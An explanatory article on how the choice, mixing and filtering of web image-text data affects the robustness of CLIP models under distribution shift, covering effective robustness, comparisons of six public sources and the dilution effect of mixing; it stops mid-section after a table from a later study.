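# How the choice, mixing and filtering of web data affects the robustness of image-text models

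## Image-text training and the measurement of robustness

An image-text model is a neural network that learns from images paired with captions. It assigns a list of numbers, called an embedding, to every image and every text, and training makes the embeddings of a matching image and text similar. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers collect the pairs from the web, mostly without labelling them by hand. Sources include Flickr photographs with their titles, Reddit posts, Wikipedia illustrations and general crawls of web pages. These models can sort images into categories without any training on that task, and they often lose less accuracy than older classifiers when the test images change in style, viewpoint or origin.

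How well image-text models keep their accuracy on changed images depends on the image-text pairs used to train them. Researchers have swapped one data source for another, mixed sources and filtered large collections, measuring how each choice affects accuracy on changed images. Understanding their results requires some knowledge of how CLIP works and of effective robustness, which separates resistance to change from general accuracy at recognising objects.

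### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer for images, and a Transformer for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and a learned linear map projects each vector into a shared space. The model then rescales the vectors to length one, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector equals their cosine similarity.

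Training works on batches. For a batch of N pairs the model computes all N × N similarities s(i, j) between image i and text j. Only N of these belong to real pairs; the other N² − N join an image to some other image's caption. The loss for image i is

−ln [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

which is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier that must pick the right caption out of N. The temperature τ, which training adjusts along with the weights, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. A second term does the same for each text, with the sum running over images, and the total loss averages the two. To make the choice hard, Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. They drew them from a private collection of 400 million, which they had assembled by looking for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. They settled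 on this loss for its efficiency: in their tests it reached a given accuracy on ImageNet about four times faster than a comparable model that had to predict the words of the caption.

The user can choose the classes when classifying an image, because the loss doesn't refer to a fixed list of categories. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the user puts each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", the text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, and the model predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Adding "A photo of a" before the class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name, and averaging over 80 different phrases added another 3.5.

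### ImageNet and its shifted versions

The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has 1,000 object classes and about 1.2 million labelled training images, many of them from Flickr. A separate set of labelled images is used for testing. To study robustness, researchers test the same model again on images collected differently but with compatible labels. Switching to these images is called a natural distribution shift if they are unmodified. Adding noise or blur to existing images creates a synthetic shift. Work on CLIP often uses the same five natural shifts.

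The mildest of these test sets is ImageNet-V2. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the original test set closely. They collected Flickr images from a similar period, gave paid annotators the original instructions and kept 10,000 images. Models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Years of tuning on the old test images don't seem to explain the drop, because the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues attribute it to slightly harder images, since they could recover the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images in their pool. How much of the drop is real is debatable. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite a reanalysis that corrects for statistical bias in the new set and leaves a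 drop of only 3.6 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues built a much harder test, ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, embroideries, toys and similar depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so ImageNet-R consists of the kinds of images they were meant to exclude. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary test images from those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

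ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced the dataset, which was made by searching for images, removing the wrong ones by hand, and flipping or rotating some of the rest to bring short classes up to 50. ImageNet-R includes many of the same line drawings, so the two are not independent tests.

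ObjectNet contains photographs of objects that are rotated, set against random backgrounds, and shot from unusual viewpoints. The comparison uses only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a critic found doubtful labels in ObjectNet, but that a substantial drop in accuracy remained after he accounted for them.

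Unlike the other test sets, ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They come from a pool of labelled images downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives the set's size as 7,500 images in 200 classes. Because of this selection, the relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A has a sharp bend. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. Some studies leave the set out of their plots because of this bend.

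### Why raw accuracy misleads

Comparing scores on the shifted set alone, the simplest way to compare two models' robustness, can mislead because those scores also reflect ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on shifted images, but its accuracy falls 14 points from the standard test, compared with 5 for the first. They found that in many cases an apparent gain in robustness was due to higher ordinary accuracy.

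The size of the drop is also an unreliable measure of robustness. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under any shift. Among real models, the drop varies with accuracy. When Recht and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-V2, the early network AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the much later PNASNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. PNASNet's drop is nearly two points smaller, although its training included nothing aimed at robustness. A fair comparison requires knowing what accuracy to expect under the shift at each level of standard accuracy.

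### The linear trend

A model's expected accuracy on shifted data can be estimated from its standard accuracy because the two have a nearly linear relationship across models. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them "standard", meaning trained on ImageNet alone, without any robustness technique. When shifted accuracy is plotted against standard accuracy, the standard models lie close to a straight line, which explains practically all the variance for ImageNet-V2 (r² of 1.00) and 95% for ObjectNet. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an R² of 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 with 219 models.

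These fits use transformed accuracies. An accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, but a straight line can. Recht and colleagues fitted one to raw percentages on ImageNet-V2, with new accuracy equal to 1.11 times the old minus 20.2 points, and for any model below about 18% on ImageNet that formula gives a negative number. The logit transform avoids the problem by stretching the range over the whole number line:

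logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), with the inverse expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as long as the step from 50% to 55%, which fits the intuition that gains are harder to make at high accuracy. The probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, has almost the same shape. Taori and colleagues used the logit, and Miller and colleagues used the probit. The main justification for both is the empirical finding that the points lie closer to a line.

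Miller and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, to test what moves a model along the line and what moves it off. They trained models ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, varied the settings, stopped training early, and cut the training set to random subsets as small as 1%. Accuracy changed a great deal, but the models stayed on the same line. Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNet-V2 after shrinking the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32. The line is therefore useful for studying data, because adding or removing examples of the same kind moves a model along it, and a departure from it suggests that something else has changed. However, these experiments only tested random subsets of existing datasets, not larger datasets.

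The line does not always hold, though. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new one. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can reverse it, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse under the shift. Because web captions are noisy, researchers should check that the line holds for each test set.

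### Effective robustness

Where the line holds, it supplies the missing expectation. Taori and colleagues fit it to the standard models on the logit scale and convert the result back into an accuracy. For a model with standard accuracy x, the predicted shifted accuracy is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where w is the slope and b the intercept of the fitted line. The effective robustness of a model f is the part of its shifted accuracy that the prediction misses:

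ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f)

Suppose w = 1 and b = −1, and a hypothetical model scores 60% on ImageNet. The logit of 0.60 is about 0.405; subtracting 1 gives −0.595, and expit turns this into a predicted accuracy of 35.6% on the shifted set. If the model scores 45% there, it has about 9.4 points of effective robustness. A second hypothetical model scores 80% on ImageNet and 57% on the shifted set. The baseline predicts 59.5% for it, so its effective robustness is −2.5 points, although it scores 12 points higher than the first model on the shifted set. Someone deploying a classifier would probably choose the second model, but the first is of more interest to someone studying which training data produced the more robust model.

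Effective robustness is a residual, so it can fall while shifted accuracy hardly changes. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier on CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, average accuracy on seven shifted sets fell slightly, and nearly all of the effective robustness disappeared. Effective robustness can also rise because a model gets worse. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried over a hundred ways of phrasing the class names. Some increased effective robustness, but only by making the model worse, and blending its predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Taori and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed a companion measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a technique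 brings about. Some techniques have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but ResNet-50s with such training scored 8.5 points lower than without it.

A value of ρ also describes a model's robustness on one shifted test set, not its robustness in general. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the claim that techniques other than adding data fail on natural shifts, and proposed a method that trains on heavily distorted copies of the images. Combined with an earlier technique of the same sort, it cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2% and left its error on ordinary images almost unchanged. Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R, measuring an effective robustness of 10.2 points, but found that the new method had none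 on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

Following earlier work, *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) defines robustness by comparing performance on two test sets, regardless of the model's training data, because it is unclear what would count as familiar data for a model trained on a broad web crawl. ImageNet then serves as the reference for every model, which is open to objection when the models being compared were trained on different data.

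### What makes CLIP robust

Taori and colleagues found that only larger and more diverse training sets improved robustness to several natural distribution shifts, and they did not do so reliably. On ImageNet-V2, models pre-trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points of effective robustness, while a model trained on 300 million images at Google scored −0.23 points. CLIP's zero-shot models improved robustness far more, closing up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. They lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

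Fang and colleagues traced the difference to the training distribution. They paired 463,622 ImageNet images with their original Flickr texts and trained CLIP on them. The resulting model was about as robust for its accuracy as an ordinary classifier trained on the same images. A network trained without any language model on YFCC, a Flickr collection, came close to the robustness of a CLIP model trained on that collection. Contrastive losses on ImageNet images alone added little or no robustness. Language helps mainly because captions make it easy to gather diverse images. Nguyen and colleagues then used six public web sources to study which data, and in what combination, improve robustness.

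## Six web sources compared one at a time

Fang and colleagues compared only two training sets, and one of them had fewer than a million images. Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to six public sources with at least five million pairs each, and trained CLIP models on one source at a time.

| Dataset | Origin | Pairs used | Text paired with each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million | Users' titles and descriptions |
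| LAION | Common Crawl | 15.5 million | Alt-text |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million | Alt-text |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 million | Post titles |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | Captions printed below images |
| Shutterstock | Shutterstock | 15.5 million | The site's captions |

### What the datasets contain

LAION and CC-12M both use alt-text, which web pages supply for screen readers and for when an image fails to load. Much of it is useless, so both datasets depend heavily on cleaning. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted images and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped very short texts, very small images and duplicates. They then used an existing CLIP model to compute each pair's CLIP score, the cosine similarity between its image and its caption, and discarded every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose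 by looking at examples. Nguyen and colleagues took a random sample of the remaining 413 million pairs, so the LAION data in their experiment had already been filtered by another CLIP model.

In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) used rules to choose the image-caption pairs for CC-12M. For example, a caption had to contain a noun and a determiner and overlap with the labels that image-recognition software gave the picture. The rules were looser than those for CC3M, an earlier set of 3.3 million pairs, to include more rare concepts. This made the captions less accurate. Two annotators judged that 76.6% of a sample of 100 fit their images well, compared with a reported 90.3% for CC3M. The full dataset has 12.4 million pairs, but images disappear from the web over time. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) reports a downloaded copy with only 10.0 million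 pairs, and dead links probably also explain why Nguyen and colleagues had only 9.6 million.

YFCC and RedCaps consist of pictures that people posted for others to see. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes the collection behind YFCC, which has 99.2 million photographs that users uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. Many have a camera's file name as their title. Radford and colleagues kept only the 15 million or so with a title or description in natural English. The remaining captions can still describe the picture poorly. For example, one caption in a random sample reads "To link or not to link, that is the question".

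Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) argued in *RedCaps* that the quality of data depends on its source and on why people created it. They expected captions written for other Reddit users to need little cleaning, so they focused on choosing forums. They picked 350 by hand, favouring those with photographs and descriptive titles over those with memes, drawings or screenshots, and avoiding forums devoted to pictures of people. For privacy, they also removed 1.2 million images in which software detected a face. Only about a third of the detections they checked were correct, and most of the rest were masked faces, statues and animals.

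WIT had the strictest quality control. Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues (2021) built it from Wikipedia pages in 108 languages. They removed maps and icons and greatly reduced the number of flags and logos. They also asked raters whether the texts in a sample of pairs described the images, and the raters judged 98.5% of the pairs favourably. Nguyen and colleagues used WIT's English captions that appear directly below the images. They collected the Shutterstock data themselves in 2021 from the stock-image site, which offers photographs, illustrations and vector drawings.

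The sources therefore differ in their images, captions and selection methods. Swapping one dataset for another measures the combined effect of these differences. It can't separate, for example, how much of LAION's performance comes from Common Crawl and how much from the CLIP filter. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this for LAION and YFCC, and suggest comparing LAION with an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl.

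### Results on the four shifted test sets

All the models used a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, and the standard training run made 16 passes over the data. Training ran on eight GPUs with 128 pairs on each, for a batch size of 1,024, one thirty-second of OpenAI's. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of training pairs and settings such as the number of passes to get a line for each source rather than a single point. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

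Comparing lines matters here because the models trained on different numbers of samples. Sixteen passes over WIT come to about 80 million samples, and the same number over Shutterstock come to almost 250 million. That difference alone gave the Shutterstock models a large advantage in ordinary accuracy. If the linear trend holds, the advantage moves them further along their line without raising it.

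All six sources produced almost the same trend on ImageNet-V2. This test set is a close imitation of the original ImageNet, so one kind of web data has little opportunity to help more than another. Someone who tested only on ImageNet-V2 would have concluded that the choice of source doesn't affect robustness.

The other three test sets separated the sources, each in a different way:

- On ImageNet-Sketch, Shutterstock gave the best accuracy under the shift.
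- On ObjectNet, RedCaps gave the most effective robustness.
- On ImageNet-R, with its paintings, toys and sculptures, LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock did much better than YFCC, RedCaps and WIT.

The way the datasets were built may explain some of this pattern. Shutterstock has many drawings, while RedCaps has everyday photographs of pets, food and hobbies from forums selected partly for their lack of drawings. The single-source experiment doesn't test this explanation because it doesn't vary the proportion of drawings within a source. LAION and CC-12M had similar effective robustness on all four test sets, even though LAION was filtered with a neural network and CC-12M with rules. Both took alt-text from a broad range of websites, which may matter more than the difference in filtering.

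No source was the most robust on every test, and WIT's careful curation did not put it ahead. This is compatible with the raters' approval of WIT, because they judged whether a text suited its image. Wikipedia captions often consist of a name, such as "Monte Cimone" (a mountain) and "HLA-A29" (a protein), both from a random sample. These captions may be correct, but they do little to teach a model what a broom or a teapot looks like, which is the kind of knowledge that ImageNet and its variants test. CC-12M's captions fit their images less reliably, yet it was still among the leaders on ImageNet-R.

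The choice of caption may also have weakened WIT's results. In *DATACOMP*, a benchmark for comparing training sets, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found that WIT worked best with a different text, the description on the image's Wikimedia page. The result for WIT therefore applies to only one way of pairing Wikipedia's images with text, and a better pairing might change it.

### How fast a source teaches

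Effective robustness leaves out something that anyone building a dataset needs to know, which is how much accuracy a given number of pairs will buy. Nguyen and colleagues measured this data efficiency separately. They drew random subsets of each source, from 1 million pairs up to a maximum of 15 million, trained a model on each, and recorded its error on ImageNet and the four shifted sets, averaging over three runs. They plotted the logarithm of the error, a common choice because error often falls roughly as a power of the number of pairs n:

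E(n) = A · n^(−α), so that log E(n) = log A − α · log n

A larger α means error falls faster as the dataset grows, while A sets the overall level of error. Error fell much faster for some sources than for others, and the differences depended on the test set. LAION and CC-12M had very similar effective robustness but behaved differently when the subsets were small.

The two measures can rank sources differently because effective robustness depends on the height of a source's line, while data efficiency depends on how quickly a model moves along it. Suppose that a model with ImageNet accuracy x has a shifted accuracy of expit(logit(x) − 0.5) if trained on a hypothetical source P, and expit(logit(x) − 1) if trained on another, Q. P is more robust at every level of ImageNet accuracy. But if ten million pairs bring a P model to only 25% on ImageNet and a Q model to 40%, the P model scores 16.8%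 on the shifted set and the Q model 19.7%. With ten million pairs, Q is therefore the better choice even for shifted images. A P model that reached 40% on ImageNet would score 28.8% on the shifted set, but it would need more pairs than P might contain.

Captions may explain why models learn faster from some sources than from others. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compares CLIP with SimCLR, which learns from images alone, on small subsets of several datasets. The choice of dataset hardly affected SimCLR's performance on new tasks but greatly affected CLIP's. CLIP did better than SimCLR when trained on COCO, whose captions people wrote to describe the images, but worse when trained on 100,000 pairs from YFCC or CC3M. YFCC captions are more varied than COCO's and often add to the picture instead of describing it. These results are compatible with the robustness that Fang and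 colleagues obtained from YFCC images alone if captions mainly affect the speed of learning and images mainly affect the height of the line. However, neither experiment covered all six sources.

### Quality as a single number

Data efficiency already makes it hard to rank sources from best to worst, and measurements by Gadre and colleagues make it harder. For each of four sources, they trained a CLIP model on 5 million random pairs, so that no source had an advantage in size. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over ImageNet and its four variants. They also computed each source's average CLIP score with two OpenAI models, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14.

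| Source | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy, ImageNet and variants | Average CLIP score, smaller model | Average CLIP score, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M | 27.8% | 34.0% | 0.306 | 0.268 |
| RedCaps | 26.8% | 31.5% | 0.281 | 0.240 |
| YFCC | 22.6% | 24.6% | 0.262 | 0.198 |
| Shutterstock | 21.0% | 28.3% | 0.314 | 0.273 |

Shutterstock has the highest CLIP score under both models and the lowest ImageNet accuracy. CC-12M comes first on both measures of accuracy. Without Shutterstock, the order of the sources would be the same in all four columns, so CLIP score has some value as a guide to accuracy. Shutterstock scores well because CLIP score measures how well captions match their images, and stock-image captions match well. But a dataset with accurate captions can still have too few pictures of the right things, and a score averaged over image-caption pairs doesn't reveal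 that.

Shutterstock also ranks differently in the two accuracy columns, behind YFCC on ImageNet but ahead of it on the average. If the average gives the five test sets equal weight, the Shutterstock model averaged about 30.1% on the four shifted sets and the YFCC model about 25.1%. These figures can exceed ImageNet accuracy because some of the variants have far fewer classes to choose from. Shutterstock was therefore 1.6 points worse on ImageNet but about 5 points better under shift. This advantage, which ImageNet accuracy alone would not reveal, is consistent with Shutterstock's strong results on sketches and renditions in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

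The table gives accuracies at a single dataset size, and the ranking of sources can change as training continues. Fang and colleagues reached 37.9% on ImageNet with all 15 million YFCC pairs, compared with 22.6% in the table, although their training set-up may have differed in other ways too. When Gadre and colleagues increased the number of samples seen in training from 12.8 million to 128 million, a LAION sample overtook CC-12M in ImageNet accuracy. Describing data as "high-quality" is therefore incomplete without specifying the test and the training budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating each candidate source separately, on several shifted test sets.

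### From 15 million pairs to 400 million

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, at least 25 times as many as any model in the six-source comparison. Repeating the comparison at that size would have been too expensive, because training just one of OpenAI's ResNet-based models took 18 days on 592 GPUs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their conclusions should still apply at that size because effective robustness doesn't depend on the amount of data. They point to the regular trends among OpenAI's models of different sizes. They also cite the developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, who reported that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's. Finally, they rely on the random-subset result of Miller and colleagues, which held for subsets as small as 1% of a dataset. By comparison, 5 to 15 million pairs is between 1% and 4% of 400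 million.

The evidence from subsets is the most relevant, but it suggests only that models trained on a random sample of LAION fall on the same line as models trained on all of it would. It is less helpful for RedCaps, where the experiment already used nearly all 12 million pairs. A RedCaps of 400 million pairs would need other forums, with other kinds of pictures, and its models might not stay on the same line. The OpenCLIP observation has a different limitation. Small models trained on the six sources follow different lines on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, so they can't all share a line with OpenAI's models on those tests. They could all do so on ImageNet-V2, where the source made no difference.

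The linear trends are also uncertain for weaker models, because Nguyen and colleagues observed them only in models with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet. Their theory predicts that all the lines meet at the accuracy of random guessing, which would make sources look more alike as models get weaker, but they did not test models below 10%. This matters in practice for a source like WIT, because the models that Gadre and colleagues trained on it for 128 million samples reached 9.6% at best.

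Even if the lines stay fixed, data efficiency at 15 million pairs doesn't show which source will give the most accurate model at 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues call their efficiency measurements initial because they did little tuning for each source. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares trends fitted to models trained at several scales. It covers much larger datasets and uses ImageNet accuracy and the retrieval of matching images and captions instead of effective robustness. The trends favoured OpenAI's private 400 million pairs for classification and Re-LAION, a LAION dataset of 1.4 billion pairs, for retrieval. The ranking of datasets therefore still depended on the task at about a hundred times the scale of the six-source experiment.

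## Mixing sources and the dilution effect

No single source produced the most robust model on every shifted test set, so Nguyen and colleagues tried combining sources. A model trained on both RedCaps and Shutterstock, for example, might do well on both ObjectNet and sketches. In input mixing, they trained one model on image-text pairs from several sources. In output mixing, they trained a separate model on each source and averaged the models' predictions. Both methods produced models with intermediate robustness.

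### Training one model on several sources

In their first experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and compared them with models trained on 15 million pairs from just one of the two. Because every training set had 15 million pairs, dataset size could not explain any difference. When they plotted accuracy on the shifted test sets against ImageNet accuracy, the mixture's line lay between the lines of its two sources. The pattern is easiest to see on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Mixing makes little difference on ImageNet-V2, where the choice of source hardly matters.

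They then varied the ratio from all YFCC to all LAION, keeping the total at 15 million pairs. The line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. No ratio produced a line above both, which suggests that the two sources did not complement each other.

Adding YFCC pairs lowered the line even when the number of LAION pairs stayed the same. In the smaller mixtures, each YFCC pair had replaced a LAION pair, so the lower line could have come from having less LAION data. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also trained models on all 30 million pairs, which included as many LAION pairs as the LAION-only models used, plus 15 million from YFCC. The line for these models still fell between the lines for the two single sources and was almost the same as that of the mixture half the size. The height of the line therefore seems to depend on the proportions of the mixture and not on its size,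 which fits the earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that random subsets of a dataset stay on the same line.

Mixing YFCC and RedCaps in several ratios gave the same result. Each ratio produced a different line, between those of the two sources. Both sources consist mainly of pictures that people shared with other users, so the effect isn't limited to mixing a photo site with a general web crawl.

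The largest combination contained 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources, for a total of 16.2 million, close to the size of the biggest single sources. On each shifted test set, the six-source models were less robust than models trained only on the best source for that test. Equal shares are an arbitrary choice here, since they used more than half of the available WIT pairs but only about a sixth of Shutterstock's.

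Captions or CLIP's training method might have caused these results, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two sets of small images with the same ten classes. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ones from ImageNet. They kept the training set at 50,000 images, used three sizes of ResNet, and varied the number of passes over the data to get a range of accuracies. When they plotted accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images against accuracy on CINIC-10's, the lines for the mixtures again fell between those for the two datasets, so the effect can occur without text. The test is mild, though, because the two datasets overlap and each test set comes from one of the training sources. A model trained on more CINIC-10 images should do relatively better on CINIC-10.

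Nguyen and colleagues present these trends as plots, without a table of slopes or accuracies. The direction of the effect is clear, but they don't report how many points of robustness a typical mixture loses.

### What is diluted

For a given shift, a mixture has less effective robustness than its best single source, an effect Nguyen and colleagues call dilution. They also proved that intermediate slopes must occur in a simple linear model. The mixture is also more robust than its worst source, which the term "dilution" does not convey. For example, adding LAION to YFCC improves robustness on ImageNet-R.

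Dilution concerns models with the same ImageNet accuracy, so a model trained on a mixture may still be more accurate on shifted images if the additional data raises its accuracy on both test sets. In the earlier hypothetical example, source P has the higher line, but with ten million pairs each, the P model scored 16.8% on the shifted set and the Q model 19.7%.

Suppose that a model trained on all twenty million pairs follows a line halfway between theirs, expit(logit(x) − 0.75), and reaches 42% on ImageNet. It scores 25.5% on the shifted set, which is better than either single-source model. A P model with 42% on ImageNet would score 30.5%, so the mixture has 5 points less effective robustness than P. But if P has only ten million pairs, it may be impossible to train a P model that reaches 42%. Among the models that can be built, the mixture is the best choice, despite the dilution.

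The experiment with all 30 million pairs is the closest real case. The larger mixture stayed on an intermediate line, but that doesn't establish whether its accuracy under distribution shift was higher or lower than that of the LAION-only models. Determining this requires the accuracies themselves, which can't be inferred from dilution alone.

### Averaging the predictions of separate models

Output mixing might seem a way around dilution, because each model keeps what it learned from its own source. The procedure works as follows:

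1. Train one CLIP model on each source, saving a copy after each pass over the data.
2. For a test image, compute each model's logit for every class. In CLIP this is the similarity between the image and the class description, divided by the temperature.
3. Average the logits for each class over the models, using copies from the same pass, and predict the class with the highest average.
4. Measure the accuracy of these predictions on ImageNet and on the shifted test set, and plot the result as one point. Repeat with copies from other passes to get a line.

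With m models, the averaged logit for class c is

z̄(c) = (1/m) · [z₁(c) + z₂(c) + … + zₘ(c)]

Averaging logits differs from taking a vote because a model with a larger gap between its logits has more influence. If one model gives "teapot" a logit of 5 and "broom" a logit of 3, and another gives them 2 and 6, the averages are 3.5 and 4.5, so the prediction is "broom".

Nguyen and colleagues averaged the logits of models trained separately on YFCC and LAION. On every shift they considered, this ensemble fell on the same line as a single model trained on equal numbers of pairs from both sources. Ensembling therefore diluted robustness in the same way as mixing the data. They found the same match for an ensemble of six models, each trained on 2.7 million pairs from one source, and for an ensemble of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

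Because of this match, a developer can use output mixing to forecast the effect of adding a data source. Suppose a developer has a model trained on 5 million YFCC pairs and 5 million LAION pairs, and is considering adding 5 million from CC-12M. Training a new model on all 15 million pairs, with 16 passes over the data, would take 240 million samples. The developer can instead train a model on the CC-12M pairs alone, which takes 80 million samples, and average its logits with those of the existing model. Nguyen and colleagues tried both and found that the averaged predictions followed the same line as the model trained on everything. They got the same result in two more tests with 3 million pairs per source, which added either Shutterstock or RedCaps to a mixture of YFCC and CC-12M.

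The savings grow with the number of candidate sources. Six sources can form 57 combinations of two or more. Six single-source models would be enough to estimate the line for an equal mixture of any of these combinations, provided that the match also holds for untested ones.

The forecast estimates only the line, not where on it the new model will fall, so it can't show whether the additional data will raise accuracy enough to make up for dilution. It also seems fairly coarse. In the tests with 3 million pairs per source, Nguyen and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, even though the new source supplied only a third of the combined pairs. If the points still fell on the expected line, the method probably can't distinguish between mixtures with similar ratios.

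Generative vision-language models, which answer in text, also need a way to choose data proportions without training a model on every candidate mixture. *MaD-Mix* (2026) notes that most methods developed for language models train small proxy models, which is hard to combine with the several training stages of a vision-language model. It instead calculates the proportions from the embeddings of a partly trained model. It aims to balance datasets that teach different skills, so it doesn't test whether mixing dilutes robustness.

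### One shift or several

Nguyen and colleagues advise dataset builders to sample more from the higher-quality sources after evaluating each source separately. They warn that sampling at random from every available source to make a dataset more "diverse" does not improve it. They recommend averaging predictions to speed up the search for a good mixture, and suggest that future methods select individual samples or subsets instead of merging whole sources.

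This advice is easy to follow when only one shift matters. If the model will classify sketches, and Shutterstock has the highest line on sketches, then adding other sources lowers effective robustness, and the only reason to add them would be accuracy, as with P and Q. For several shifts, "higher-quality" has no clear meaning. The six-source mixture did worse than the best single source on each test, but the best source varied between tests, so a developer who needs one dataset for all of them can't choose a source that is best on every test.

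In a hypothetical example, source A gives 20 points of effective robustness on sketches and 2 on unusual viewpoints, while source B gives 4 and 12. Robustness changes in proportion to each source's share of the mix.

| Share of A | Sketches | Viewpoints | Average | Weaker of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 7 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 31% | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

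Using A alone gives the highest average. Whatever the numbers, if robustness on every shift changes linearly with the mixing ratio, the average does too, so no mixture can have a higher average than the better single source. Mixing can instead help avoid a very weak result on any one shift. A mixture with about 31% A has the highest minimum score, although it is diluted on both tests. A third source that gave 10 points on each shift would raise that minimum further, but ranking sources by their best result would overlook it because it wouldn't be the best source for either shift.

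The advice also depends on what counts as a source. LAION and CC-12M were among the best on ImageNet-R, yet both combine pictures from a huge number of websites. If dilution applies within them too, some part of LAION should give more robustness to any particular shift than the whole. This makes the case for selecting individual pairs stronger than the case for choosing between Flickr and Common Crawl. It also means the experiments don't show that narrow collections are better than broad ones.

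### Later tests of dilution

The straight-line assumption matters because, if it is wrong, a small amount of a second source could bring a large gain with little loss. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested mixtures at a larger scale and with more clearly separated types of data. They divided part of LAION into photographs and renditions, then trained CLIP models on about 57 million pairs, replacing some of the photographs with renditions while keeping the total the same. The table gives average accuracies on several photographic and rendition test sets, from which they had removed images of the wrong type.

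| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

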